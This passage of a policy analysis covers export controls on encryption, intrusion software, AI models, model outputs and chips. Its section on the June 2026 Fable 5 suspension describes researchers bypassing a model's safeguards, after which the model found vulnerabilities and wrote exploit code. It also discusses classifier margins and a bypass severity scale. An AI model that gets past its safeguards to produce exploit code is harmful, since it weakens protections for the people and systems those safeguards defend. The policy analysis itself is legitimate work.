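A model trained on private radar recordings to steer one listed missile would therefore fit the tests well, because its maker designed it for the missile, the missile's performance depends on it, and nobody has published it. A general model that recognises thousands of kinds of object fits none of the tests, though it may supply most of what a weapons engineer needs. Its maker did not specially design it for any weapon, and the engineer could probably use a competitor's model instead. If its weights are public, it may be exempt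 altogether.

Cremean gives a similar example of retraining a model that recognises harmless flying objects to recognise incoming missiles. She writes that this can take a couple of lines of code and freely available data, and cites a software company's guide to training one's own model. This probably understates the work involved, since good pictures of missiles are scarcer than good pictures of birds, and an army would want a far more reliable model than a hobbyist would.

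How much a list protects depends on this cost. A buyer who is refused a licence will choose the cheapest of the remaining options:

$$\text{cost after refusal} = \min(c_{\text{adapt}},\ c_{\text{abroad}},\ c_{\text{smuggle}})$$

These are the costs of adapting something unlisted, buying from another country, and getting the item illegally. Suppose a government put Portuguese and Finnish translation programs on its control list but not Spanish ones. A buyer who already owned the Spanish program from the earlier example could adapt it to Portuguese for €2,850 or to Finnish for €53,500. The control on Finnish programs would therefore be a much greater obstacle, unless another country sold one for €1,000.

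### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the decades after the Second World War, almost all encryption was military, and the State Department licensed it as a munition, mainly on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA). In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau describe how this policy became untenable once computers had to exchange private information.

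A deal in 1992 gave easier approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month, so for a key of *k* bits it would have needed roughly:

$$T(k) = 2^{\,k-40} \text{ months}$$

At 56 bits, the key length of the US government's own standard for unclassified data, this comes to about 5,500 years. Key length was an ideal threshold in that anyone could measure it, but it did not separate civilian from military needs. Diffie and Landau point out that encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

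The limit also weakened security inside the United States, where encryption was legal, because American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and producing a stronger version for the home market was expensive. In 1996 a National Research Council expert panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

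The exemption for published information did not separate civilian from military technology any better. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a textbook that contained the full code of several strong encryption methods. The department ruled that the book was in the public domain, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. Karn (2000), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, mocks the ruling for implying that foreigners can't type the code in from the book. Two federal appeals courts later held that the US Constitution's protection of free speech extends to source code, although one withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether AI model weights are also speech, but wants any licensing system to protect speech regardless.

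In January 2000 the government mostly stopped basing its controls on key length and began basing them on the product and the buyer. Companies could freely export mass-market products of any strength. They could also sell other products to businesses abroad, but sales to foreign governments and exports of equipment such as custom-built telephone switches remained restricted. These restrictions still served the intelligence agencies, whose main target was national communication systems.

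Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser export controls, but they think the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Few civilians wanted strong encryption during that time, and the policy failed only when banks and online shops needed encryption as strong as that used by armies. The growth of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, also made the controls easier to avoid, because foreign programmers could add encryption to a program that had left the United States without it.

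### Intrusion software

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on tools for breaking into computers and spying on their owners. Negotiators later told Just Security, an online forum on law and security, that they had meant to restrict commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers study.

The entry first defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and either to extract data or to change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside. It then applied controls to the systems that command and deliver such software, and to the technology for developing it. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) criticised these two steps early on.

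The definition was supposed to describe what software does, whatever its owner wants. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argues that this can't work, because a program has no standard path except the one its programmers intended. A feature that hardly anyone uses may be deliberate, and people have sometimes recognised such a feature as a security flaw only after 20 years. Ordinary tools also change what a program does, as when a security patch makes it run new instructions from outside. Bratus concludes that the definition still depends on intent, in a form that people can reinterpret after the fact.

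His argument is strongest against the definition itself. The rule on delivery systems was narrower, and a spyware company's control console looks different from a patch. But the rule on technology for developing intrusion software had no such limit, and researchers who explain a flaw often have to explain how to exploit it.

When the United States proposed to adopt the entry in 2015, Google (2015) warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss vulnerabilities across borders by email, in bug reports and sometimes in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises almost 300 public comments. Many commenters said the entry was too broad and technically inaccurate, would burden legitimate business, and could cripple security research.

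The government went back to renegotiate, and in December 2017 Wassenaar published amendments. They referred specifically to "command and control", which describes attackers' tools more closely. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

The 2021 US rule added an exception that lets companies send these items to most countries without an individual licence. The exception is limited for some foreign governments and for private users in certain countries. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

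These changes probably removed most of the burden that Google had feared, though there are no good figures. For the existing product categories that the rule affected, the Bureau counted 980 shipments in 2020, 120 of which would have needed a licence under the new terms. It had no such data for the new categories, which include intrusion tools.

### Software for analysing satellite images

The third case was a control on AI itself. On 6 January 2020 the United States began to require a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, to analyse pictures tied to places on the map. The software also had to do all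 of the following:

1. let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, through a graphical interface;
2. adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network to detect the object;
4. find the object in new images by matching its "rotational pattern".

The description excluded any program that lacked even one of these four features, however useful it was to an army, and any software that trained a different kind of network. None of the features is distinctively military, and a city could use all four to count its houses. Finding a vehicle is much the same task for a traffic planner as for a targeting officer, so no list of features would have separated the two uses.

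The rule's wording was vague as well as narrow. SPIE, an international society for optics, complained in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that the rule left "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern" undefined. Read broadly, the rule might cover the software that self-driving cars use to map streets. SPIE also cited evidence that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement were already working on comparable or better software. SPIE spoke for members with a commercial interest, but the rule's text is plainly ambiguous.

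The Bureau had put the software in a temporary category, where a control lasts one year unless the government extends it. The government can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the control to its international partners. The United States proposed this control to Wassenaar, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the control both times. Extending it beyond three years would have required a senior official to find that it served national security or foreign policy.

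The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software would come off the list, and shows no later renewal. A copy checked in June 2026 has the same date, so the control appears to have lapsed. Exporters would still have to follow the end-use rules, which apply to American products whether or not they are listed.

Because of the pandemic, this is weak evidence about whether the Wassenaar states would ever have agreed. It does suggest that control lists are poorly suited to fast-moving software, since the technology changed a great deal in three years, which was not enough time for the negotiations.

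### When a model's answer is an export

These cases all concerned products that an exporter could examine before sending them. But a language model writes a new answer for each user, and some answers may contain information that needs a licence. Under both sets of US regulations, the need for a licence depends on what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

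Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which works on AI policy and export law. The institute worked with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, and asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon or equipment.

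The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy matters legally as well as practically, because the regulations cover information *necessary* to design or make an item, and a wrong blueprint presumably isn't necessary. The test is therefore clearer evidence that developers have a legal problem than that foreign armies have gained anything.

Much of what a model writes is already public and so exempt from export controls. But a model may combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. A private answer to one user also doesn't count as publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question. The article argues that the company that runs a closed model is probably the exporter, and that it could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model.

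A company that runs a chatbot can't easily comply with export controls. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result also depends on who receives it. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be entirely forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to answer in seconds, and its users can lie about where they are. If the company instead blocked every subject on the control lists, its chatbot couldn't help with much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other ordinary engineering, while foreign competitors might go on answering.

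The article therefore recommends that agencies focus on the most sensitive subjects, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information.

### When a safety test is an export

Export law can also restrict the people who check whether models are dangerous. Sharing controlled information with a foreign citizen counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that this affects biological safety tests because evaluators deliberately try to get a model to produce dangerous information, then share the results with colleagues. Many of the best specialists are not American.

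A licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. They can wait, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law. A separate rule forbids Americans anywhere to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not cover honest safety tests, but the government had not confirmed that when they wrote. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such tests.

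The licensing burden depends on what information is shared. Commerce requires no licence to share certain biological technology with citizens of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's stricter rules, which cover agents modified for military use, have no comparable exemption, even for Britons or Canadians. Both departments can issue permits that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a company that dropped a test because of these rules, so it is unclear how much the rules have reduced testing.

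The same law may also encourage testing. If a company could be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, it has good reason to find out beforehand what the model can produce. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep this incentive but make exceptions, based on who is asking and why, for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

### Lists or end uses

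The best argument for lists is that exporters can follow them by comparing a product with a published description, without having to guess what a buyer intends. Even Bratus sees the appeal of not judging intent, though he thinks this is impossible for software. Countries can also agree on a text more easily than on which foreign buyers to trust.

Control lists can remain useful for AI where the listed item is hard to rebuild. A foreign army may be able to download a general vision model but not another army's labelled radar recordings, so controlling those recordings, or a model trained with them, could hinder that army. Cremean favours such narrow controls. She points out that although people can make bombs from ammonium nitrate fertiliser, this doesn't justify strict controls on a product that farmers need and other countries make.

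End-use control doesn't require a technology's civilian and military uses to be technically separable. The government can allow a general model to be exported to a hospital but not to a weapons laboratory. In two of the three cases, the government kept a technical description but came to rely more on who the buyer was or what the buyer would do. In the third, only the end-use rules remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) took a similar approach to computing by restricting remote use of advanced chips according to who the customer is.

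SIPRI recommends expanding both list-based and end-use controls. Governments could add specific entries to their lists, for example on facial recognition systems, with technical parameters that would also help to classify the related data and models. They could also extend end-use controls to buyers who might use AI to gravely violate human rights. At present, exports to a police force that wants to track dissidents may fall outside the catch-all rules because the purpose is not military.

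A control-list entry for facial recognition would be difficult to write. Unlocking a phone and searching a crowd both rely on the same comparison of faces, so an entry covering the software would cover both uses or neither. An entry covering complete systems, with many cameras and a large database, would exclude phones, but an airport might buy the same system as a secret police force, so officials would still have to consider the buyer.

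End-use control has its own weaknesses. A rule that depends on what exporters know can reward those who don't ask how their products will be used. Software crosses borders without passing a customs officer, so authorities may need digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. SIPRI also finds no international agreement on which military and security uses of AI are unacceptable, apart from those that existing weapons treaties cover. A sale that one country refuses may therefore be legal in another.

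End-use control is weakest for open-weight models because their developers have no list of buyers to check. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for these models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

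## Export controls on AI models and computing since 2025

Since January 2025, governments have tried to apply export controls to AI at several different points: a model's weights, access to a model over the internet, particular AI techniques, and the chips that models run on. The four main measures draw their lines in very different ways:

| Measure | What needs a licence | Where the line falls | Outcome |
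|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights, and advanced chips | For weights, the computing used in training | Not enforced, and mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models, and access to them | The user's nationality | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Chinese draft list, October 2026 | Some of 23 AI technologies; the others could not be exported at all | Purpose, performance and training data | Open for comment until 15 November |
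| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve certain customers | The amount of computing, and where the customer has its headquarters | In force since 19 November |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended existing controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, put model weights on the US control list. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule also covered models trained in other countries on chips made with US technology.

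A common rule of thumb for the number of operations used to train a language model is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 33.3 trillion tokens. Its weights would need no licence under this rule if the developer stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, but they would need one at 34 trillion. The threshold measures the scale of training, regardless of what the additional text is about, who the customer is or what the model is used for.

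BIS measured models by training compute because it considered this a "reasonable proxy" for how well a model performs. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. Smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing.

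Some evidence supports the proxy, since hazardous knowledge rose closely with training compute in the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues compared. But models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A compute threshold would have treated O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models identically, despite their very different knowledge of dangerous biology. It would also miss the computing used after training, for example to let a model work on a problem for longer. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

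The rule exempted all published weights, even those of models above the threshold. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it thought the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. The beneficiaries it listed included small research groups working on safety and small companies that make translation programs.

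People who fine-tune a published model and keep the result private were exempt too, up to an allowance of:

$$A = \max\left(2 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25\,C_{\text{open}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{open}}$ is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. By the rule of thumb, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models from scratch took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and the allowance is nearly 900 times that. Almost anyone adapting an open-weight model, for harmful or benign purposes, would have stayed within it.

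A further exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. This makes marginal risk part of the law, measured against a baseline that rises whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI found for cybersecurity in July 2026, a closed model would become exempt after roughly that long.

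However, the comparison was to use an aggregate of common benchmarks, which can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top US models on ExploitBench. A closed model with an ordinary overall score that was exceptionally good at developing exploits could therefore have escaped the control because an open-weight model matched its overall score.

The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet, so customers abroad could continue to send requests to hosted models. BIS was mainly worried about possession of the weights, because someone who has them can more easily remove the safeguards, and a terrorist group that obtained them might have the model's full abilities permanently. BIS therefore planned to refuse most applications to export controlled weights, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries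 and territories. The rule thus treated having a model's weights as much closer to harmful use than having an account.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule in May 2025, but that month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce it. As a result, nobody found out whether the rule drew the line in a good place. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the entry for model weights.

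### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. By Friday the US government had put both under export control.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter to Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have either model. The requirement covered foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States, whom the Diffusion Rule's control on weights would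 have exempted.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick signed a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure therefore regained access to the model with fewer safeguards while the public still could not use the better-protected one. This makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted safeguards.

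The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been on sale for three days and unavailable for 19.

### The legal grounds

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for exports the published rules might otherwise allow. BIS cited the Commerce Department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited its own power to require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable.

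Mayer Brown considers two parts of the letter new. First, if the letter controlled the models themselves rather than their weights or source code, Commerce had never done that before. Second, the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, so there was nothing to apply the "required" test to.

The letter also treated access over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no code or controlled technology. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS did not yet have that power.

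The directive was also much broader than the risk, because it responded to a danger from Chinese or Russian military intelligence by requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world. A legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

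### Offensive capability or routine defence

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. The government's view is known mainly from the letter's legal grounds and from press reports that Mayer Brown summarises. According to those reports, the government was concerned that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. A foreign intelligence service with an ordinary Fable 5 account might then have had something close to Mythos 5.

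Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If Kimi K2.7 could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have kept this ability from China.

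Anthropic said the safeguards had blocked such ordinary work because its classifiers block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, in addition to clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones such as looking for vulnerabilities. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get answers only to requests in the margin, and Anthropic said every bypass reported by then was of this minor kind. It knew of no bypass of the most serious kind, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

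Maintainers and attackers often ask for the same things, so the labels "offensive" and "defensive" do little to settle the matter. A more useful measure is how much uplift the bypass gave over what the same user could get elsewhere. If every other model could write the same demonstration, the uplift for that task was about zero.

This is a strong argument about the results in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the bypass itself. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so it had the same capabilities, and only safeguards kept users from them. Easy examples can't show whether the technique would have worked on hard ones. A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. It also matters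 how much help the weaker models had, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

Two outside views bear on the dispute, but neither resolves it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, however. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the worry about the models' abilities was reasonable but did not assess the bypass technically.

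Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the incident minor. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which fits Anthropic's account but also fits the simpler explanation that the company had fixed the problem. With the government's involvement, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so blocking the technique did little to restrict the behaviour that had alarmed the government. The block would be useful mainly if the technique could also lead to more dangerous behaviour.

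The episode also showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skilled effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first score measures marginal risk, and the third measures part of the distance to harm. A bypass like the one Amazon reported would presumably score low on the first. The draft did not set a score at which a government should step in.

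On 26 June another developer, which had shown its new models to the government before launch, said that at the government's request it would release them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, using the temporary category that once held the software for analysing satellite images. Companies would then know in advance which models needed a licence, but BIS would have to find a measurable feature that distinguishes dangerous models.

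Keeping the controls in place would have delayed wide access to comparable capabilities for only a limited time. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, and Moonshot was releasing its weights publicly.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology named 40 technologies that they planned to add to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biotechnology. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, but they can apply for a licence to export a restricted one.

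The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, but only restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in answers to journalists published the same day. The ministry justified the prohibition by saying that such technology could help people attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems or get around national defences, and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups.

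Other entries depend on data or purpose. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the prohibited technologies also include AI models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a Chinese state-media account, adds that models trained on less sensitive "important data" would be restricted. AI agents above a certain performance level would also be restricted, or prohibited if built specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. According to the commentary, how strictly a technology is controlled depends on where people use it and whom it serves.

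It makes sense to treat malicious code and vulnerability discovery differently, because defenders search for flaws all the time, while few people have an honest reason to export a system for producing malicious code. Anthropic's categories for Mythos Preview make a similar distinction. The split also matched what models could do in early 2026, when they found flaws far more easily than they exploited them.

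Newer models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra have closed much of the gap between finding serious flaws and exploiting them, so a system that can find them may now be able to exploit them too. If a company complied with restrictions by removing its model's ability to exploit flaws, the model would probably become a worse defensive tool and raise more false alarms.

The names of the two entries also don't make clear where building an exploit belongs, although it is the skill on which the work of defenders and attackers overlaps most awkwardly. An exploit is a way to get an attacker's malicious code running, so building one goes beyond discovering a vulnerability but is not quite the same as writing a virus.

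The prohibition is hardest to apply to general models. If it covered every model able to write malicious code, it would cover most good programming models, which the ministry clearly doesn't intend, since it says the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. But limiting it to systems built to write malicious code would leave out the most capable ones, because models such as Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro seem to owe much of their hacking skill to general improvements.

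The draft is also lenient about open-weight models. It would give automatic licences to companies that publish AI technology openly and exempt technology already in the public domain. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the new registration procedure and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. A developer could therefore legally export a general model with strong hacking capabilities from China by publishing it, but would need a licence to privately sell a much weaker tool built only to find vulnerabilities.

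China's approach to remote access was the reverse of the American one in June. The Ministry of Commerce said its controls would depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners could go on using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export, although a company that kept it in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft distinguishes mainly between using a model and possessing it, which leaves companies to stop misuse by their remote customers.

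The list was still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November, and the final wording could change how a product is classified. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone who transfers or licenses one of the 40 technologies abroad must first register the export, stating the technology's purpose and recipient. This gives the ministry a record of recipients before it decides which exports to block.

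### Remote access to advanced chips

The newest US measure controls the chips on which people train and run nearly all large models, without distinguishing between models or skills. The same chip can run a translation program and then a weapons simulation, and a data centre that rents out chips can measure how much a customer uses them far more easily than it can tell what the customer is doing with them.

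The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could rent them from someone else without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces the freedom to rent to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access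 "a path of least resistance" for those trying to avoid the chip controls.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS had always written its own rules before, according to a Council on Foreign Relations fellow cited in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

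"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100 chips}$$

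This is a lot of computing for most businesses, but very little for a company training a frontier model. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, a realistic rate for training, 760 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of the Diffusion Rule's threshold:

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{760 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

The rule will therefore cover many customers who are far from training a frontier model. It applies equally to a Chinese online shop that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers' questions and a military contractor with the same number. The licensing process may separate them later, but the shop and its data centre must first bear the delay and uncertainty.

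The rule also burdens companies with no Chinese customers. It adds licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips might be diverted from there. Buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exclusion, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to independent data centres abroad will get much closer scrutiny. An operator has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and keep checking, since the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future supplies.

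There are no good figures for the total burden on harmless users. It is probably smaller and more concentrated than the burden of the June directive, which cut off everyone who used Fable 5. Small customers from any country are exempt, and large customers from most countries can rent chips as before, although local data centres in the five added countries may have fewer available. Most of the burden falls on large Chinese companies, whatever they use the chips for, and on the data centre operators in Southeast Asia that hoped to serve them.

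The rule can slow an organisation that needs a great deal of computing. A Chinese developer that wants to train a frontier model abroad now has to get a licence, find enough computing at home, or go without the model. Most training runs of that size have civilian purposes, but a government worried about military uses of general AI may accept hindering them, because a frontier model would bring many military uses closer at once.

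Export controls on chips mostly raise the cost of building a general capability. They do much less to limit misuse that begins with an existing model, because adapting a model usually takes far less computing than training one. The fine-tuning studies with published budgets used a single chip for eight or ten hours. In the translation example, even a tenfold rise in the price of computing would add only about 16 per cent to the cost of getting from the Spanish program to a Portuguese one. The distance from a general capability to a harmful outcome therefore stays nearly the same for anyone who can download the model.

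The rule also has no effect on a criminal group that isn't connected to a company in one of the listed countries. For the companies it covers, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so the rule's reach depends heavily on when BIS regards data centres as linked. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way data centres are counted together to be key issues for industry in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.
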